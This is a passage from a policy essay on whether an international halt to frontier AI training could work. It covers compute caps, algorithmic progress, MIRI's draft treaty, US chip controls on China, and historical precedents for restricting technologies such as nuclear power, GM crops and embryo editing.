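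Inventing a method takes far less compute than getting the full benefit from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett looked up how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. He found that about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 1/250,000 of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders and Casar bill would pause training.

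These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute that the inventors and their colleagues used. Compute requirements are also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would slow invention more. But researchers short of chips would also look harder for ideas they could test with little compute, as Hicks's theory of induced innovation predicts.

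Together, the two studies suggest that a cap may not be enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the bill's limit. Another invention as good as the transformer could therefore come from a small laboratory and greatly improve models that were still legal.

### What cheaper hardware changes

Better price-performance makes training cheaper for a developer who obeys a cap on operations, but it doesn't allow a bigger training run. A cap on the number of chips allows more computation as chips get faster, so the law has to weight each chip by its speed.

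Cheaper hardware matters most to someone who is cheating. Barnett puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, a little below the figure in *From AGI to ASI*. Suppose a forbidden training run would cost $100 million today. The table shows its cost after five years if chips improve at Barnett's rate:

| Progress over five years | Cost of the same result |
|---|---|
| Better chips only | $27 million |
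| Better chips, and algorithms improving 1.57-fold a year | $2.8 million |
| Better chips, and algorithms improving 3-fold a year | $110,000 |

The first sum is small for a government but large for a criminal gang, while a wealthy hobbyist could afford the last. A cheaper project also needs fewer chips and less electricity, so satellites and power meters are less likely to reveal it. Most of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms, which suggests that a government concerned about hidden projects should worry more about published methods than about faster chips.

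Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming processor costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models may be tuned to the tests, so the real delay was probably somewhat longer. A similar bias affects comparisons between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models four months behind, but *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

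Home computers caught up so quickly partly because companies kept training better large models for the small ones to learn from. A halt would end that help, but people could still run the models they had already downloaded, on better chips every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models fit in about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived.

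### AI that does AI research

Most proposed halts would leave existing models in place, and these models can already help find better algorithms. The strongest evidence that this help is large is METR's November 2026 assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

OpenAI's figures are more uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very large piece of work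 rose from about 2% to 8% in a year, which is a separate sign that AI is helping the company.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The companies may differ in how well they use AI, or in what they count as progress.

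All three companies have enormous computing resources, which a halt would limit. If AI did double the pace of algorithmic research anyway, the low estimate of 15 years for a 1,000-fold gap would fall to under eight. There are reasons to expect less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them:

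capability = training compute × quality of algorithms, where quality counts only up to the level of training compute

If training compute stays at 10 in the model, capability can never exceed 100, even if automated researchers raise the quality of algorithms to a million. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard ceiling, but the model shows why automated research on a fixed stock of chips could stall. Phil Trammell adds in a July report for Epoch AI that millions of automated researchers would also be limited by the need to divide up their work and combine the results.

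### A draft agreement

MIRI's governance team has written the most detailed plan for dealing with these problems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty in fifteen articles, which they published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, with a technical body to run inspections and update the rules. It would work as follows:

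1. **Cap training.** Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones need no permission. A lower cap of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist.
2. **Gather the chips.** Within 120 days, members move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.
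3. **Follow new chips.** Inspectors track AI chips from the factory to a declared site. Members don't sell them to countries outside the agreement, and the council can limit yearly production.
4. **Check what the chips do.** Inspectors use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If they cannot tell what a site is doing, its operators switch the chips off.
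5. **Restrict research.** Members ban or monitor work that would make general AI more capable, cut the compute it needs or help people evade inspection.
6. **Investigate and enforce.** The council can order inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Penalties begin with sanctions and can extend to sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

The agreement's caps are strict enough to have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, along with 50 to 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. The university team's protein model would be legal, and the technical body could exempt medical systems and driverless cars even if they exceeded the cap.

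The draft's limits on unmonitored clusters and on training are meant to work together. At half of full speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper one of 10²⁴. A cheater might link many small clusters over the internet to go faster, which is why the draft restricts research on that kind of distributed training.

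Large sites would be much easier to verify than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use partly by the traffic between chips, since training needs much faster connections. Chips that report reliably on their own work would reduce the need for people on site, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

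The draft's central weakness is that both members of the council have to agree to a special inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each country would keep its own spies, satellites and protected whistleblowers. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would not learn from it what was in the building.

One assumption is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so people could keep using them. They warned that more capable models would require controls on use as well as training. If METR is right about Anthropic, the best models are already capable enough to require those controls, or nearly so. A government adopting the draft now would then have to monitor how people use these models or take them away.

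### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor to prevent the same capabilities shrinks by two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to check home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. At Patel and Han's slower rate of improvement, the limit would take about six years to reach one chip.

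A sudden discovery could be worse than steady progress, because it would give governments no time to adjust. The invention of the transformer is the usual example. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another paper like the one that introduced the transformer might make superintelligence practically impossible to prevent. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but suggest that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies.

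That figure is a guess, and what it implies depends on how many people could do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If 0.1% of them ignored the law, that would be 70 people, and police could probably find most of them. But at least several million people know the basics of AI. If the number were ten million, 0.1% would be 10,000 people. Most of them would discover nothing important, though more might with help from capable AI agents.

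The objection from free inquiry is that the draft would forbid members to let anyone publish, teach or fund prohibited research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately widen the restricted area for 30 days, so a doctoral student's thesis might become illegal overnight. In the United States this would raise a constitutional problem. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

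Much of the work that improves AI is also ordinary computing. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no training compute to develop, and several were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Patel and Han's largest gains came from choosing better text, often by filtering web pages, which search engines also do. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This leaves unclear whether a team studying proteins could develop a training method that also works for language.

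Enforcing the rules against a government would be harder still. A state that refuses inspections of its military data centres would probably also refuse inspections of a secret research programme, and a country without such a programme cannot easily prove it. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers and notes that a government would struggle to recruit many of the best ones unnoticed. That works while progress depends on a few famous people, but he accepts that it would work far less well once AI could do their jobs.

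A research ban would probably slow progress in algorithms a good deal, mainly because large companies would stop paying for the work and nobody could publish it openly, but it would not stop progress entirely. Supporters of free inquiry can fairly ask whether the extra years are worth giving officials power over what scientists may study. The answer depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

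### American chip controls on China

The United States has been trying a partial version of such limits since 2022. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Chinese companies remain free to study algorithms and train whatever models they can.

The controls appear to have held back Chinese hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

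Chinese models have fallen less far behind, trailing American ones by about seven months according to Finke. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, seven months is about a fourfold gap, compared with the 14-fold gap between the two data centres. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies also smuggled chips and rented them in other countries. Distillation from American models and better algorithms probably helped too. DeepSeek appeared to match OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months while using less training compute.

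Barnett's catalogue may explain why the controls did little to slow research. Most of the innovations he studied needed no more hardware than Chinese laboratories already had, so he expected export controls to have little effect on the pace of new algorithms there. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for its V3 model, though this count may overstate its share because companies tend to cite their own work.

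Washington has since tried to close one of the gaps. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The same month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to this computing power. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, but it suggests rented chips mattered a great deal.

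A worldwide halt would be tighter than these controls in some respects, because there would be no foreign data centres to rent and no new frontier models to copy. But China never agreed to the controls and has strong reasons to evade them, while American companies have led the field and shown which methods work. The controls are therefore better evidence about a halt that one bloc imposes on another than about one that both accept. They do show that a shortage of chips can delay a determined country by months without stopping its research.

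### How a halt ends

If a halt can only delay AI research, the people who design it have to decide what happens when it ends. Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none included a definition of success that, once met, would end the agreement. Most only explain how a country can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members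 would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. Their agreement has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to consent to loosening it. A departing country would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This protects the halt from impatient governments, but a government may refuse to sign an agreement it can leave only by giving up its data centres. Finke's version is easier to accept, but it ends unless members agree to continue.

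If the cap has a fixed end date, companies could also stockpile chips, collect data and plan enormous training runs for the day it expires. Those runs could cause the sudden jump that Carlsmith listed among the dangers of restraint.

The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, a hundred times the draft's cap. Suppose governments enforced that cap for five years and companies kept their data centres for permitted work, replacing old chips with better ones at the same total cost. At Barnett's rate, the new chips would be 3.7 times as powerful. When the cap ended, developers could train with about 370 times as much compute as it had allowed.

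Better algorithms would add less to the jump than it might seem, because developers under a cap can use an improved method as soon as they find it, so most of its benefit arrives gradually. The exception is a method that works well only at large scale. In the extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, if researchers have stored up enough good algorithms, ten times as much training compute gives 100 times the capability. Gundlach and colleagues report results suggesting that a milder version is possible, and they point out that such a method can look unimpressive in a small model, so nobody would know in advance how large the jump would be.

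Even so, the jump would not leave AI further ahead than if there had been no halt. If effective compute had kept growing tenfold a year, it would have increased 100,000-fold over the same five years. The danger is that society would face several years of progress within months, perhaps with safety methods that researchers had tested only on smaller models. Whether that is worse than reaching the same level sooner but more steadily depends on how well people used the delay.

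Governments could make the jump gradual by raising the cap in steps, as Finke suggests. If the cap doubled every six months, developers would need more than four years to use the whole 370-fold increase, and inspectors could stop the increases if a new model looked dangerous. This works only while the agreement is in force. If it collapsed because one country withdrew, the other countries would have a reason to use all their chips at once.

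Limiting chip production during the halt would make a sudden collapse of the halt less dangerous, since less unused computing power would be available to switch to training. It would also leave fewer chips for people running permitted models or simulating the weather.

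## What happened when other technologies were restricted

Governments have restricted useful technologies many times, so Harris's claim can be checked against history. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, makes this check in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. Nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future, so the listener might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened, because regulation held back only one industry.

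Heninger is answering people who expect a future without AGI to be disastrous. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in 2022 that either people make AGI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". Heninger also doubts that an industry stopped in one country simply moves to another. Most invention in a field happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and suppliers have gathered over decades, and other countries cannot easily reproduce those concentrations.

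His essay grew out of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harm to others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

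These sums measure what society gave up, not what any company gave up. Pfizer would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing its trials a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973 the American government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for repeatedly tightening its safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The first reactors begun after 1978 and later completed were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where work started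 in 2013.

The case study estimates what this cost. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and better rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, then:

saving = 4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year if the new nuclear plants replaced coal, or about 2,000 if they replaced gas. Much of that benefit would go to the public, so the companies that build reactors had less reason to fight for it.

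Regulation was only part of the problem. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled many plant orders. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* describes an analysis of 50 years of construction data, in which changes in safety rules explained only some of the excess cost. Later plants built to the same design cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper. If builders were also becoming less efficient, looser rules would have saved less than $16 billion.

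Other countries carried on with nuclear power when the United States slowed down. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, and China and India are each building at least ten reactors. But Heninger points out that these countries still use types of reactor developed before 1970, which suggests that the American slowdown held back invention elsewhere too. The United States stopped expanding nuclear power but didn't give up reactor technology, since its Navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines.

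The American slowdown may now be ending. In November 2026 the regulator approved the construction of four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical works in Texas, the third permit for an advanced reactor that year (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). Dow, which owns the site, has not decided whether to build the reactors, which would start up in the early 2030s at the earliest (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) notes that costs remain high across the industry.

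### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998, without passing a law to that effect. Approvals resumed in 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had unduly delayed them. The EU now lets companies import many GM crops, but its farmers can grow only one, an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998 and planted mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban farmers from growing even approved crops, and more than half have done so.

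European farmers gave up something of value by not growing GM crops. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, mostly from outside Europe, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. But Europe didn't give up all the benefits of the crops, because its farmers had good conventional seed and could feed their animals on GM soya from the Americas.

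Some work on genetically modified (GM) crops moved out of Europe. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, and the American company Monsanto stopped seeking approval to grow new GM crops in Europe a year later. Europe's rules kept GM crops out of its own fields, but farmers elsewhere now plant them on more than 200 million hectares.

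Europe also kept using genetic modification in medicine. Denmark's Novo Nordisk makes insulin with modified yeast, using the same basic methods seed companies apply to maize. Regulators could treat the two differently because yeast in a sealed tank is easy to tell from a crop in an open field. The permitted and forbidden uses of a frontier AI model are much harder to tell apart.

Gene editing has made the GM rules harder to apply. Inspectors can find a foreign gene with a DNA test, but a small edit may look exactly like a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules anyway. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many of these plants.

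### Civil supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a sonic boom, which sounds like a sudden bang to people on the ground. In 1964 the American government tested how the public would react to these booms by having military jets make more than 1,200 of them over Oklahoma City in about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

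Despite the ban on supersonic flight over land, the British and French airliner Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only Air France and British Airways flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and the oil price rose sharply in 1973. The ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have justified more aircraft and a better successor. But the ocean routes stayed legal and no other company built a supersonic airliner for them, so the economics alone may have been enough to stop supersonic travel.

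Ordinary jets were a good substitute, and they kept improving. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new airliners burned about 45% less fuel in 2014 than in 1968. These improvements made travel cheaper but not faster.

The FAA banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. A speed limit is easier to check than a noise limit, but it gave manufacturers no reward for designing quieter supersonic aircraft, which would be just as illegal over land. A compute cap has the same drawback, since it treats safe and dangerous large models alike. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic jet without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise limit instead. No airline flies faster than sound today, 53 years after the ban began.

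### American money for embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for research and possibly for replacing damaged tissue. Scientists obtain them by destroying human embryos a few days old. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on lines of cells that already existed, but not on new ones. Companies, states and charities could still fund work on new lines. Scientists who used both federal and other money had to keep separate laboratories. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them of little use for treating patients.

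Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what this did to American research. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a government list, and counted the later papers that cited them up to 2007. For comparison they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after discoveries in the United States, but no new policy affected the second. In simplified form, they calculated:

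relative American output = (American ÷ foreign stem-cell papers) ÷ (American ÷ foreign RNA-interference papers)

Suppose Americans and foreigners start out publishing equal numbers of papers in both fields. A few years later, for every 100 foreign papers in each field, Americans publish 90 on RNA interference but only 36 on stem cells. American science has declined slightly in general, so 36 should be compared with 90 rather than 100, which means American stem cell output has fallen to 40% in relative terms. The actual analysis also adjusted for the age of each original paper and how often scientists tended to cite it.

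American output fell 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then narrowed to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The richest institutions recovered best. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average and was almost back to normal after 2003, while output at other institutions fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State funding came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so in December 2005.

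The method compares American scientists with foreign ones, so a surge of new work in Israel or Singapore would look the same as a decline in the United States. Some of the early fall may also reflect uncertainty after the 2000 election, before Bush had announced any rule. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison, the shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They think that comparison is less reliable because scientists could easily switch between the two fields.

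The study is good evidence that withholding public money, while leaving private money alone, set American scientists back a few years. A similar policy would do much less to frontier AI, because companies pay for nearly all the work. The study is weak evidence about the effects of a ban, because the United States never had one.

President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, though Congress still forbids federal spending on research that destroys embryos. In 2007, a Japanese team led by Shinya Yamanaka had already found a partial substitute by turning adult human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. Their work supports the idea that inventors look for ways around whatever has become scarce, although scientists had other reasons to want cells that match the patient.

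### Heritable human genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can be passed on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

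Many countries had already banned the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this. In a survey published in 2020, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it and none that explicitly allowed it.

This restriction has held without any control over equipment. Editing tools are cheap, and thousands of fertility clinics have most of the other skills required. The world learned of the twins from journalists and from He himself, not from an inspection of his laboratory. Others were deterred by the law, the danger to the child and the near certainty of losing their careers.

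People also had fairly little reason to edit embryos, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing the cells of existing patients, which does not affect their children, went ahead quickly. British and American regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. The restriction on editing embryos may be weakening now that the research is attracting money. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

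### A seven-month pause and a call before the fact

Biologists stopped some of their own work in July 1974, after Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One example was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

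The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments and everyone expected it to be short. It also had a clear purpose, which was to work out rules for containing the organisms. A pause in AI research would need an equally clear purpose.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for restraint at a much earlier stage, warning against creating mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror bacteria themselves, thought nobody could do it for at least a decade. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make useful drugs. Almost nobody would lose anything today by giving up mirror bacteria, since no company sells them and hardly anyone's job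 depends on them. It is too early to know whether the restraint will last once the bacteria are easy to make.

### The cases compared

The table gives the answers for the five main cases, with frontier AI for comparison.

| | Value to its makers | Substitutes | Easy to see? | Did work move abroad? | Did other fields advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Moderate; much of the benefit went to the public | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Yes | Building continued abroad, mostly with old designs | Yes |
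| GM crops, Europe | High for a few seed companies | Conventional seed, imported GM feed | Mostly, by DNA test | Yes | Yes, including GM medicines |
| Supersonic airliners | Low after oil prices rose | Ordinary jets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | High for scientists, low for companies | Older cell lines, later adult cells | Partly, through grants and papers | Partly, through joint projects | Yes |
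| Heritable genome editing | Low so far | Testing embryos | No | Little so far | Yes, including editing in patients |
| Frontier AI | Very high | For some tasks | Large training runs only | Likely, unless the main countries join | Uncertain |

In all five cases, other fields kept advancing, which is strong evidence that people can stop one useful technology without stopping the rest. Every restricted technology also had a substitute, which fits the argument by Mechanize's founders that technologies with substitutes are easier to restrict. But the substitute did not have to be equally good. Americans built hardly any reactors and kept burning fossil fuels, even though the air pollution caused thousands of early deaths a year.

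None of the five technologies was both enormously profitable for its makers and without substitutes. The cases are therefore much better evidence about whether a halt would wreck the economy than about whether governments could resist pressure to end it.

### Reasons to think AI is harder to stop

AI is worth far more to its developers than nuclear power was to reactor builders. The $16 billion a year that Americans might have saved with cheaper nuclear power is less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. Savings and revenue aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much more money AI companies have for lobbyists and lawyers. A LessWrong commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* added that investments in AI pay back faster, because a company can train a model and start selling it within a year, while a reactor takes many years to build.

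Heninger answered in 2023 that politicians do not know whether AI will deliver what its makers promise, because people promoting other technologies make similar promises. That answer is much less convincing now that governments can see the revenue AI brings in and have seen models find thousands of serious software flaws.

Armed forces want AI too, and they lost little in the five cases. The FAA's ban applied only to civil aircraft, and the navy kept its reactors. The closest military precedent is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspectors, and secretly continued its own programme. A halt to AI research that relied on promises would be open to the same kind of cheating, and a country that cheated would gain more.

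A finished model is also easy to copy. Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, because anyone who copies it already knows that it works and what it is good for.

AI Impacts points out that the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, which may be their most serious difference from AI. Someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevented 95% of them would prevent most of the harm. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a halt on AI research would have to work better than the ban on heritable gene editing, which has failed at least once and led to three children with edited genes.

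### Reasons to think AI is easier to stop

Frontier AI depends on chips and chipmaking machines from a few suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML. Nobody has comparable control over embryo editing, and seed companies can breed GM crops in many countries. American chip controls have already delayed Chinese companies by months, and an agreement between the countries that control the supply should be more effective.

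Large training runs are hard to hide, which also makes a frontier data centre more like a nuclear power station than like He Jiankui's laboratory. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long halt. The slow development of reactors after the 1970s supports this, although AI researchers could now get help from existing models.

AI research doesn't face the strong disapproval that protects some of the other restrictions, such as the ostracism that doctors face for editing embryos. Engineers get bonuses for training more capable models. Opinion can change quickly after an accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. But AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well against AI research as it did against research on cooling the planet, because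 so many people have already built careers on AI.

Taboos can also break suddenly. Climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years papers on the subject had increased more than 20-fold. Disapproval helps most to halt research when the law supports it, as with embryo editing.

Regulators might be another source of caution. AI Impacts observes that officials take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but seldom when they block something useful. This incentive kept American reactors and vaccine trials under tight control for decades. An AI regulator with the power to refuse permission would probably become cautious for the same reason, which is an argument both for and against creating one.

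### Missing cases and long delays

Any list of restricted technologies leaves some out, because people remember the inventions they use and soon forget those that were stopped early. Suppose governments tried to stop 40 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians remember 18 of the 20 failures but only five of the successes, restriction will seem to have worked in five of 23 cases, or 22%, when it worked in half of the 40.

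It is just as easy to overestimate how well restrictions work. AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its collection can show that restraint happens but not how often it works. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. Some technologies on such lists may also have failed because they were not much good. Supersonic airliners, for example, might have disappeared without any ban, in which case it would be wrong to credit the law.

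Whether a restriction counts as a success also depends on how long it has to last. Europe's freeze on approving GM crops lasted less than six years, and Bush's limit on stem-cell funding lasted less than eight. For 35 years, no one in the United States began building a reactor that was later completed. Heninger says that most of the evidence concerns worldwide pauses of about 50 years, which helps in judging whether a halt could last a century but not much in judging whether it could last a thousand years.

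Harris argued that only a catastrophe could stop AI permanently, and none of these cases disproves this. The ban on supersonic flight outlasted most of the officials who wrote it, but a president eventually ordered its repeal. Heninger does not think a police state would do better over many centuries. He thinks a restriction lasts only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping.

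## How much other progress depends on better AI

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize doubts that the rest of the economy would carry on after a halt to AI as it did when the United States stopped building nuclear reactors. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, and make an exception only for AI because of its dangers. Barnett argues in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth.

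### Pausing electricity in 1880

Barnett starts from simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises growth rates tenfold or more. If those models are right, AI will eventually drive most new inventions and improvements in living standards, and stopping it would be "like halting technology itself". He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

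Harris moved from technology in general to AI without saying why the two should be linked. Barnett's reason is that AI may become a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that makes other inventions possible. On his account, people could stop AI alone today with fairly little loss, but not once other fields had come to rely on it.

The history of electricity fits this only partly. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist suggests that Americans may have needed all these inventions to keep growth at 2%. A pause in electrical research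 in 1880 might therefore have slowed growth gradually, as engineers ran out of ways to improve steam engines and gas lamps.

The effect of stopping research also depends on when it stops. Freezing electrical technology in 1880 would have left people with almost no electricity, since Thomas Edison did not open his first New York power station until 1882. If governments had frozen it in 1930, people could still have spent decades connecting farms and putting existing motors into factories. AI in 2026 is somewhere between these two stages, already useful in many jobs but still improving quickly.

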